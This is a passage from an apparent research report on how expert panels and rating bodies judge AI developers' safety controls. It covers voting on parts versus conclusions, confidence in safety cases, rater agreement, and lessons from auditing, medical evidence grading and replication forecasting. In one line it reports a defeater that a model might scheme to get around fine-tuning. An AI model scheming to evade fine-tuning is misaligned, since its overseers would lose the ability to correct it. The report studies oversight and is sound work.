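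The panel could also leave some questions open. List and Pettit show that its answers will not contradict each other if it adopts only those with more than (k − 1) ÷ k of the votes, where *k* is the number of questions. The example has four questions, so an answer needs more than three quarters of the votes, which means at least four of the five experts. The panel would then conclude that at least one objective falls short, without deciding which. That describes its opinions accurately, but the company would not know what to fix.

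Such conflicts can be common. In the five-expert example, the two ways of voting would disagree about a quarter of the time if each expert independently had a 60% chance of finding each objective adequate. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* shows that disagreement becomes almost certain in very large groups when each member independently has a 50% to 79% chance of approving each of three parts.

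### Voting on the parts or on the conclusion

One advantage of voting on each objective separately is that a company that fails can see which objective it failed on, and outsiders can challenge that finding. If experts voted only on the overall verdict, a majority could judge the controls of the company in the example inadequate even though no majority found fault with any of them.

Single objectives may also be easier to judge than the controls as a whole. Suppose each of five experts judges each objective correctly 65% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If all three objectives are adequate, an expert will rate all three as adequate only 27% of the time (0.65³). The chances that the panel approves the controls are then as follows.

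| True state of the controls | Vote on the parts | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All three objectives adequate | 45% | 13% |
| One objective inadequate | 14% | 3% |

Voting on the parts is much more likely than voting on the conclusion to approve good controls, but also more likely to approve bad ones. With a very large panel, List's argument supports voting on the parts, because the errors on each objective cancel out. A vote on the conclusion would reject the controls almost every time, whether they were good or bad. With five experts, the choice depends on which error is worse, and for a catastrophic risk a false approval is probably worse.

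In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz made a similar comparison for a decision with two parts. Voting on the parts was always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, and usually better at reaching it for any reason. Voting on the conclusion could do better on the second measure when the group was small, its members were less competent and the standard was hard to meet. All three conditions could easily apply to a panel on AI controls. Part of the advantage of voting on the conclusion is luck, because an expert who finds fault with the wrong objective still correctly rejects the whole.

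List also describes a case where voting on the parts is dangerous. A space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe. If a component is faulty, most members can tell that something is wrong, but they suspect different components. No single component gets a majority against it, so a board that votes on the parts declares the shuttle safe. Experts 1, 2 and 3 might be in this position if one hidden weakness, such as poor control over staff access, showed up differently in each objective.

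Voting on the parts also gives experts a reason to misreport their views. Expert 1 thinks that detection is weak but sees that the company is about to pass. Expert 1 can dishonestly vote against weight security as well, which reduces its support to two of five and blocks the approval. Experts 2 and 3 could do something similar, whereas a vote on the conclusion would give none of them a reason to lie. List notes that if all members care only about the final verdict and vote accordingly, both procedures lead to the same verdict, but the votes on the parts no longer show what the members believe.

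The bias is reversed for layers of defence, where one working layer is enough. Three experts may each trust only one layer to stop a thief, and each may choose a different one. Every layer then fails by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on each layer separately would reject a defence that all its members consider sufficient.

Panels can collect both kinds of vote with little extra effort. If the votes conflict, as in the example, the organisers should publish both and ask the experts who judged the controls inadequate overall what they think would go wrong. Until someone has answered those doubts, calling the controls adequate would be hard to justify, because four of the five experts think they are not.

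### Passing confidence up a safety case

A safety case shows explicitly how the overall verdict follows from judgements about its parts. It starts with a main claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The people writing the case divide this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They can then estimate their confidence in the narrowest claims and use those estimates to calculate how confident they should be in the main one. This confidence is not a measure of the risk itself, so someone who is 95% confident that a risk is acceptable sees a 5% chance that this judgement is wrong, not a 5% chance of disaster.

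In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of a published template, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) had proposed it because conventional cases worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method requires a search for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

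They examined the claim that a company needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline. This claim depends on three narrower ones: that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that staff update the safety case within five more days, and that the company shuts the system down within one day after that. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real emergency. The seventh component is the assumption that there are no delays between the steps, and all seven must hold.

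Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence each component needs for 95% confidence in the claim, if all seven have the same level *p*. They used two methods. One multiplies the confidences, and the other adds up the doubts:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 99.29%

Each component therefore needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more components.

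Multiplying assumes that the components are independent. Adding the doubts gives an upper limit on the overall doubt whether or not they are independent, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Barrett and colleagues, however, say that adding also assumes independence. The next table shows how much the independence assumption matters.

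| How the seven components fail | Confidence in the claim if each has 95% | Confidence each needs for 95% in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 95% | 95% |
| Independently | 70% | 99.27% |
| Never together | 65% | 99.29% |

So 99.3% in each component is always enough, but it is necessary only if the components mostly fail separately. Here they may not, since Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget could support all three steps. A common cause of failure, such as an underfunded team that would fail at every step, gives a chain fewer separate ways to break but leaves a set of layers without backups.

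Multiplying also gives more thorough arguments lower totals, because every extra claim that is at all doubtful reduces the result. A developer could raise the figure by leaving out an awkward assumption. Assurance 2.0 allows analysts to adjust the result upwards for a more careful argument, but that brings back the judgement that the calculation was meant to limit. A better remedy is to support a doubtful claim with two separate arguments. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound and their faults are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. As with layers, the benefit disappears if both rely on the same test.

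Barrett and colleagues tested one possible source for the confidence in each component, a Delphi panel made entirely of language models. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and had them estimate probabilities in up to five rounds. The panel stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The 99.3% figure did not come from this exercise and is pure arithmetic.

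On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, by the study's measure. They were also less extreme, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without being very informative. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of being valid, including the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

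Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times and the estimates varied little, but this shows only that the model is consistent. The seven doubts may have such similar probabilities because they are about equally serious, or because the model assigns a fairly high probability to most plausibly worded objections. If a doubt of 62% applied to one of the seven components in the earlier claim, confidence in that claim could not exceed 38%, even if the other six were certain.

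Many practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose account of Assurance 2.0 Barrett and colleagues follow, say the absolute values mean little. They recommend using the values to compare arguments or to decide which doubts to investigate first.

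No calculation can account for a defeater that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues therefore want both outsiders and the developer's own staff to challenge the argument. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers, unlike the developers, had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

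## How far raters and rating bodies agree

Every method for combining ratings depends on the ratings meaning something, so it matters whether another group of experts would have given the same ones. Disagreement limits how accurate ratings can be, because when two experts give different answers to the same question about the same control, at least one of them is wrong. If two equally good raters score many controls and their scores correlate at 0.5, neither rater's scores can correlate with the controls' real effectiveness at more than √0.5, or about 0.71, unless the raters tend to err in opposite directions.

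High agreement between raters is only weak evidence that their ratings are accurate. If every rater scores every control "partial", they agree perfectly, but their ratings don't distinguish good controls from bad ones. Experts who all trust the same system card will also agree about a filter even if the card is wrong.

### Measures of agreement

The share of identical ratings is easy to calculate but misleading, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who each call 80% of controls "adequate" and the rest "weak", entirely at random, will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians therefore compare the disagreement they observe with what chance would produce:

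agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The result is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse.

*Weighted kappa* applies this formula to two raters. It counts a gap between "absent" and "strong" as a larger disagreement than one between "partial" and "adequate", and its chance figure is based on how often each rater uses each category. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and its chance figure is based on all the ratings pooled.

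The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, used for numerical scores, is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated. One version ignores constant differences in how severe raters are, so it would be 1 even if one rater always scored exactly one category higher than the other. Another version counts such differences as disagreement, which suits verdicts of adequacy because a difference of one category can decide whether a control passes.

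To calculate alpha for the worked example, take every pair of experts who rated the same objective and square the gap between their ratings. The average is 5.4 for weight security, 2.6 for misuse safeguards and 2.4 for detection, or 3.47 overall. Then do the same for every possible pair among the 15 ratings, whatever the objective. That average is 3.05, so:

alpha = 1 − (3.47 ÷ 3.05) = −0.14

Two experts' ratings of the same objective therefore differ slightly more, on average, than two ratings picked at random from the table. Squaring the gaps assumes that the categories are equally far apart, but the version of alpha for ordered categories, which uses ranks, also gives −0.14.

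This result looks so poor partly because the three objectives have similar average ratings. If the panel also rated a fourth objective and all five experts called it "absent", alpha would rise to 0.41, even though nobody had changed their ratings of the other three. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended drawing firm conclusions only when it is at least 0.8, and tentative ones only when it is at least 0.667. A panel can get closer to those thresholds just by including a few obvious failures, and alpha is then a poor measure of how well its members agree on the difficult cases.

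### What the AI ratings disclose

Three public ratings of AI developers are the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's framework ratings and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2025). None of them includes an agreement coefficient.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate alpha for the Index. The published comments show some differences. On risk assessment, two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting reviewers choose their own weights and keeping them consistent. It could publish alpha for each domain without revealing individual grades. A separate figure for the leading companies would be even more useful, since reviewers probably agree easily that a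 company without a safety framework should get a low grade in that domain.

SaferAI's process removed the evidence of disagreement, because Stelling and colleagues revised their scores "until disagreements were minimal". Another team could still test how reliable those scores are by scoring a random sample of the 780 combinations of company and criterion without looking at SaferAI's answers, and then calculating alpha. That team would have to read the original frameworks, because SaferAI's selected quotations would leave out any passage that SaferAI had missed.

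AI Lab Watch is one person's project, so there is no second rater to compare with. Its author wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current version, and described the site there as mostly a collection of information.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has the best published figures on agreement, although its experts rated risks, not controls. They reached consensus more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle, both on who is vulnerable to a risk and on who is responsible for addressing it.

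For severity, the researchers published averages with margins of error. The average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed, and it shrinks as more experts join, even if they disagree as much as before. With 34 to 163 experts per risk, its width implies a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 percentage points in individual answers, after three rounds of feedback. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe even though their median scores were close together. They have published all their data, so anyone can calculate alpha from it.

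### Three sources of disagreement

Sustainability ratings are a useful comparison because several agencies have long rated the same companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. *Scope* is what an agency includes. One agency may count a company's lobbying while another leaves it out. *Measurement* is how agencies assess the same thing. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. *Weights* are how much each category counts in an agency's rating.

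| Source of disagreement | Share in ESG ratings | Example in AI safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Two raters read the same commitment to test safeguards, and one calls it firm while the other calls it vague |
| Scope | 38% | One rating counts safety research and another counts only written policies |
| Weights | 6% | One rating gives governance a quarter of the total and another gives it a tenth |

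When two ratings conflict because they differ in scope, both may be correct. Users should pick the one that covers what they care about, since an average would combine the two scopes in a way nobody chose. Disagreement over measurement is more worrying because at least one rater has probably misjudged the company, or the category is too vague to measure.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a *rater effect*, in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to give it better scores in individual categories. AI ratings could easily have the same problem, because one SaferAI researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, and each reviewer for the Index gives a company a single grade for a whole domain. Hiding the company's name would help little, since most experts would recognise the framework. Giving different criteria to different people would at least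 stop one person's general impression from affecting every score.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The clearest conflict between AI rating bodies is over whether Google DeepMind or Meta does better.

| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | All public documents | Weak | Very weak |
| SaferAI, 2025 policies | Safety frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
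| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Public information about safety actions | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2025 | Six domains | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Six domains | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They scored only what each framework commits a company to, and Meta's framework is more explicit about how AI could lead to disaster and about monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI gave no credit for Google DeepMind's research and model cards, which raise its scores in the other two ratings. AI Lab Watch also has a planning category, which covers preparation for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% in that category.

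The change in SaferAI's ratings over time supports this explanation. TIME reported that its first ratings, which were broader, put Google DeepMind a category above Meta. Meta caught up after SaferAI narrowed the scope. But Meta had also published its framework in the meantime, in February 2025, so part of the change may reflect real improvement in its written policies.

One of the Index's six domains covers safety frameworks, which allows a closer comparison with SaferAI's ratings. In the summer 2026 edition, Google DeepMind got a C in that domain and Meta a C-, a difference of 0.3 grade points. In the other five domains, Google DeepMind's letter grades were higher by an average of about 1.0 points. Most of the disagreement between the two bodies therefore disappears when they rate roughly the same thing. The grades are rounded, so the true gap on frameworks could be anything up to 0.6 points.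 The two bodies also rated different versions of the frameworks, as the Index used those from April 2026 and SaferAI's percentages are for earlier ones.

The remaining difference is small enough that weights could explain it. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions 25% of the total. Meta scores higher on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, but Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, the dimension that covers controls most directly. If SaferAI gave risk treatment more than about 32% of the total and divided the rest equally, Google DeepMind would rank above Meta. A reader who cares mainly about controls has good reason to prefer that weighting.

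Scope seems to matter more here than in sustainability ratings, where measurement is the largest source of disagreement, but one pair of companies is too few to tell whether that is typical. Repeating the full analysis for AI would require each rating body's score on every indicator. SaferAI publishes such scores, but the Index has only domain grades, so nobody can tell whether two reviewers assessed an indicator differently or just weighted it differently.

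### When rating bodies share evidence

Apart from this conflict, SaferAI and the Index agree closely. Both rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they rank them in the same order except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, so they agree on nine of the ten possible pairs of companies. Two random rankings would agree at least this well only about 4% of the time.

The agreement between SaferAI and the Index is less impressive because the Index relied on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain. If SaferAI overlooked a weak clause in a company's policy, the Index's reviewers may not have seen it either, and both ratings would be too high.

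The link may have been even closer in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet for that year's Index, contains percentage scores, apparently SaferAI's, for each company on each criterion. A reviewer who read the sheet would have seen someone else's scores before giving a grade, which could have anchored the grade to those scores.

Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% on that sheet to 23% in the later ratings by Stelling and colleagues, while Google DeepMind's rose from 17% to 22%. SaferAI rescored companies when they revised their frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework now covers more kinds of risk than any other, which may explain its rise. But the totals do not show how much of either change came from new documents and how much from new judgements. Meta's one-point lead in the overall ratings means very little when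 its score on one dimension fell by ten points.

The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' technical safety research, which the institute extended with newer work and more companies. This connects all three ratings, but the effect on overall scores should be limited, because the frameworks domain is only a sixth of the Index and technical research is one of four indicators in another domain. Within the frameworks domain, however, disagreement between the Index and SaferAI is more informative than usual, because it is less likely to come from differences in evidence.

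The Index is also consistent over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.70 points, and a year later by 0.69. But the institute chooses the indicators and compiles the evidence for every edition, and the panel changed little between the last two editions. A fairer test would be to give the same evidence to a second panel that had not seen the earlier grades.

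### Two panels on independent audits

Expert panels can also appear to contradict each other about a particular control. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures. The experts specialized in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Third-party audits of models before release were among the three measures that stood out, and 62% to 87% of the experts agreed that they would be effective, depending on the risk.

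*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND conducted in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts considered 11 categories of law and policy. They judged mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what to be among the least promising.

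| | Uuk and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76, from several fields | 24, all based in the US |
| Subject | 27 measures to reduce risk | 11 categories of law and policy |
| Main question | Would the measure work? | Is the policy desirable and feasible? |
| Assumption about audits | The law requires them, and they are well executed and competently overseen | None that they will be adopted |
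| Among the best rated | Third-party audits, risk assessments, and sharing of incident reports and security information | Incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards |

These experts were answering different questions. Uuk and colleagues told theirs to assume that the law required each measure and that people carried it out well, which removes the main practical doubts about audits. RAND's experts had to consider those doubts. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the study went on.

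One person could hold both views. Suppose an expert believes that well-run audits would remove 40% of a risk and voluntary standards 10%. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, this expert would rate audits higher. But if the expert also sees a 10% chance that the US will require audits and run them well, and a 60% chance that companies will follow voluntary standards, then the standards have the larger expected reduction, at 6% compared with 4% for audits.

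Feasibility may not explain the whole difference. Romanosky and colleagues also asked whether each policy was desirable, and an expert who thinks audits work might still object to making them compulsory because of the cost or a shortage of competent auditors. Others may doubt that audits reduce risk much. The 24 experts rated mandatory audits poorly overall, but we can't tell from that rating how many held each view. The experts' backgrounds could matter too, since people who study biological weapons or critical infrastructure may be more used to compulsory inspections than people who work on AI policy in the US.

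The two panels agree more closely on disclosure. One placed sharing incident reports and security information among the top measures, and the other placed incentives to find and disclose risks among the top policies. This agreement is fairly informative because the panels answered different questions, though some people may have taken part in both studies.

Feasibility can also change quickly. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states, and Illinois has since passed a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The law makes the earlier survey's assumption less hypothetical, though it does not show that audits work. A panel rating audits today could avoid the confusion by judging separately how much a competent audit would reduce the risk, how likely an audit is to be competent, and whether the law should require one.

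## What other fields show about ratings and outcomes

The most direct test of a rating is to compare it with what happens afterwards. Researchers have done this in accounting, where published accounts sometimes turn out to be false; in medicine, where new trials can overturn old estimates; and in social science, where another team can repeat an experiment. Experts in these fields usually did somewhat better than chance. But some ranked things well and judged poorly whether any of them was good enough, while others did the opposite.

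### Ranking and absolute judgement

Suppose three filters stop 30%, 50% and 70% of attacks, and two experts estimate these figures.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks actually stopped | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Expert J's estimate | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| Expert K's estimate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Expert J overestimates all the filters but ranks them perfectly, so a company that only wants the best filter should ask J. Expert K gets the average right but can't tell the filters apart. If a filter must stop at least 75% of attacks to be adequate, J would wrongly approve two of the three, while K would rightly reject them all. If the standard were 40%, though, K would wrongly approve Filter 1. J's mistakes are also easier to correct, because organisers can subtract 25 points once a few tests show that J is always 25 points too high.

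Statisticians call J's skill *discrimination* and often measure it with the *C index*. Among all pairs of one item that succeeded and one that failed, the index is the share in which the successful item had the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* means that stated chances match actual frequencies. Ranking companies requires only discrimination, but a verdict of "adequate" also requires the absolute level to be right, because it compares a control with a fixed standard.

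### Ratings of financial controls

US accounting offers the closest parallel to a developer's verdict on its own safeguards. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies state every year whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective, and the auditors of the larger ones give their own opinion. Controls are ineffective if they have at least one *material weakness*, the most serious category of fault.

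Some companies have to restate their accounts because the originals were wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied restating companies that were known to have had weak controls when the error occurred. Only 32.4% of them had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had called their controls effective, and so had their auditors.

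Rice and Weber got a similar result in a later study with Biyu Wu, described in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand and 314 admitted one only when they restated. So only 30% of the companies that acknowledged a weakness had warned investors before restating.

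Both studies start from failures, so they show how many bad controls passed but not how many good ones the auditors would have failed. They may also make the weaknesses look more obvious than they were, since a serious error in the accounts is evidence of weak controls. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) cites a finding that companies disclosed a material weakness after 88% of the restatements involving fraud.

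Donelson and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the ratings. They collected 14,093 of auditors' annual opinions on companies' controls, for fiscal years ending between late 2004 and 2007. Auditors rated the controls ineffective in 1,488 of them. The researchers then checked whether a fraud came to light at each company within three years. They matched companies that had a reported weakness with companies that never had one but were similar in characteristics such as size, losses and recent mergers. Fraud came to light after 2.49% of the "ineffective" ratings and after 0.92% of the matched companies' ratings.

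A company with a bad rating was therefore 2.7 times as likely to have a fraud revealed, which makes the ratings useful for ranking companies. They were much less useful for judging a single company. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning of corporate fraud* (2017), auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds in the study and had found the controls effective before the other 91.

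Weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as poorly trained accounting staff, predicted fraud, but those confined to one account or process did not. Donelson and colleagues read the documents on 27 frauds that were already under way when the auditor reported a weakness. Only five of these frauds were in an area where the auditor had found a weakness.

The same may hold for AI, because executives who can overrule a safety group can override any single safeguard. A panel may therefore learn more from a company's governance than from its filter. But more than 90% of the fraud cases named the chief executive or the chief financial officer, who did not need a gap in a particular process. Outside attackers need such a gap and will look for one, so ratings of specific safeguards may well predict their attacks better than ratings of specific accounting processes predicted fraud by insiders.

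### Grades for medical evidence

Unlike auditors, who have clients to keep, professional reviewers of medical research have little to gain from giving any particular grade. Many use a system called GRADE to rate how far a body of evidence can be trusted. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested a version with the categories "high", "moderate", "low" and "insufficient". "High" means the reviewers are very confident in the estimated effect and think new studies are unlikely to change the conclusion.

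Gartlehner and colleagues tested this using 50 bodies of evidence that earlier reviews had graded "high", each with more than eight randomised trials. From these they prepared 160 documents that contained only the first few trials. Two of 13 professional reviewers graded each document separately, without knowing the final result, and then settled any differences. The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if the full set of trials gave an effect of similar size and did not change its statistical significance. They used three definitions of "similar".

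They could also compare the results with expectations, because 208 people who produce or use such reviews had said what share of estimates in each category they expected to stay stable.

| Grade | Documents | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71–76%, depending on the definition |
| Insufficient | 24 | 0–33% | 54% under the strictest definition |

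The grades were too generous at the top and too harsh at the bottom, while "moderate" was about right. The shortfall for "high" could be due to chance, because it amounts to only about three documents (12 of 17, or 71%, when 86% would have been about 15). If the true rate were 86%, a result of 12 or fewer would still occur about 8% of the time. The error at the bottom is harder to explain by chance.

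The grades were also poor at ranking estimates by whether they held up. The C index, which measures how often an estimate that held up had a better grade than one that did not, was 0.56 to 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The study's design partly explains these results, because all the evidence concerned treatments that eventually earned a "high" grade. Early estimates in the sample were therefore probably more stable than usual, which would make low grades look too harsh and leave less of a difference to detect. This doesn't explain the shortfall among high grades, where more stable evidence should have helped. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) reached the partly more favourable conclusion in their title, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, but also found that effect sizes did not differ systematically between high-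 and low-quality evidence. Bias against GRADE is unlikely to explain the poor results, since some members of Gartlehner's team belonged to the group behind GRADE or had co-written the guidance that the graders used.

Like a panel rating AI controls, these graders read documents and applied ordered categories with written guidance. Their agreement was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56. They had much better evidence than an AI control panel has, because every document summarised randomised trials, and this is a reason to expect less from ratings of AI controls. However, AI controls range from nonexistent to well tested, which should make them easier to rank than treatments that all turned out to have strong support.

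Organisers of AI ratings could copy the survey of expectations. Before a panel rates any filters, they could ask the people who will use its ratings what share of filters rated "adequate" should survive a month of expert attack. If the users say 90% but only 60% survive in tests, either the panel is too lenient or the word "adequate" is misleading the users.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

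A study *replicates* if another team repeats it with new data and again finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Forecasting whether a study will replicate is similar to rating a control, because in both cases experts judge from a written account whether something will hold up when somebody tests it.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, recruited 25 people, most of them psychology researchers, to assess 25 published claims with the IDEA protocol. Other teams had already tried to replicate the claims. The average forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%).

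The same protocol worked less well on newer research. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), 98 people with experience of evaluating research and 88 beginners judged papers about the pandemic that had not yet been peer reviewed. Replication teams then ran 29 sufficiently large studies, 19 of which succeeded. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts about classic psychology experiments, using a survey and a *prediction market*, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as a forecast.

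| Forecasts | Share that replicated | Share predicted | Correlation of forecasts with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers, experienced group | 66% | 65% | 0.25 |
| COVID-19 papers, beginners | 66% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Classic experiments, market | 57% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Classic experiments, survey | 57% | 65% | 0.26 |

The experienced forecasters of COVID-19 research predicted the overall replication rate almost exactly but could hardly tell which papers would replicate. On average they classified 61% of the claims correctly, while predicting that every claim would replicate would have been correct for 66%. Traders in the market for classic experiments ranked the experiments somewhat better but overestimated how many would replicate.

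Ratings can be accurate on average and still be unreliable for a particular control. Suppose 65 of 100 controls are adequate, and a panel approves 65 at random. Its approval rate matches the share of controls that are adequate, but about 23 of the controls it approves are inadequate.

Forecasters ranked findings better in a larger programme covering 3,000 social science papers. *Large-scale human predictions* compares their forecasts with 37 replications.

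*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* tested two prediction methods, a prediction market and structured group discussion. Both had a typical C index of 0.76. The market classified 73% of the findings correctly and the groups 68%.

Experts may be less accurate when they rate AI controls than they were in these forecasts. Attackers adapt to a filter, whereas nobody who repeats a psychology experiment is trying to make it fail. Experts also do worse when conditions change. The COVID-19 study describes an earlier project in which experts predicted the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in a new setting. Predictions from both surveys and markets were right only 50% of the time. Whether a safeguard that worked on the last model will work on a more capable one is the same kind of question. However, testers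 can attack a filter within days of a rating, so a panel could learn from its mistakes far sooner than most of these forecasters did.

### Experience, discussion and betting

In the COVID-19 study, beginners were about as accurate as experienced forecasters. The experienced group knew research methods but not necessarily the subjects, which ranged from lockdown humour in Italy to the severity of the disease in older Mexican adults, so the study doesn't quite compare experts with novices.

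DellaVigna and Pope (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They ran an experiment in which people worked at a task under 15 incentives, some of them financial, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at judging absolute levels, but not at ranking the 15 incentives. Deciding whether a risk control is adequate also requires judging absolute levels.

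DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar settings did not predict which forecasters were more accurate, though measured ability did to some extent. Using signs such as effort, confidence and performance, they picked out a group of non-experts who then outperformed the experts on new forecasts. This supports testing raters instead of relying on their reputations. But the task was simple and anyone could check the numerical results, so a non-expert's good judgement may help less on a question such as how well a network's defences would withstand a government's hackers.

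Structured discussion has had mixed effects on accuracy. Among the 25 people in the study by Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 20 became more accurate after discussion. Of their 625 judgements, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 did not change. Individual Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25 before discussion, and the average fell by 0.03 afterwards. In the COVID-19 study, however, experienced groups classified 69% of claims correctly before discussion and 64% after, while beginners improved from 59% to 66%.

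Wintle and colleagues list the share of findings that markets and simple surveys each classified correctly in four earlier projects. In the surveys, people gave forecasts without any discussion.

| Project | Survey | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 58% | 71% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |
| Experimental economics | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 67% | 75% |

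The markets did better twice and equally well twice. In experimental economics, the share of studies that replicated was also 61%, so predicting success every time would have worked just as well. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pools data from four projects with 103 findings and reports correlations above 0.5 between forecasts and outcomes for both methods, with the markets somewhat ahead. However, a market needs an outcome to settle the bets, so it could forecast the result of next month's jailbreak tests but not whether a control would stop a catastrophe that may never be attempted.

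### When raters do well

Raters seem to do better when they have no stake in the result, can see what they are judging and get frequent feedback. None of these studies varied all three conditions experimentally, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing cases.

The strongest evidence on raters' stakes comes from accounting. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report existing control weaknesses if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to report them if the auditor put in more effort or if the auditor or management had recently changed. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had reported a weakness in advance were 5–10% more likely to face a class action and 15–26% more likely to lose top managers, according to the American Accounting Association. Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that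 the earlier report made it hard for managers to claim that they hadn't known.

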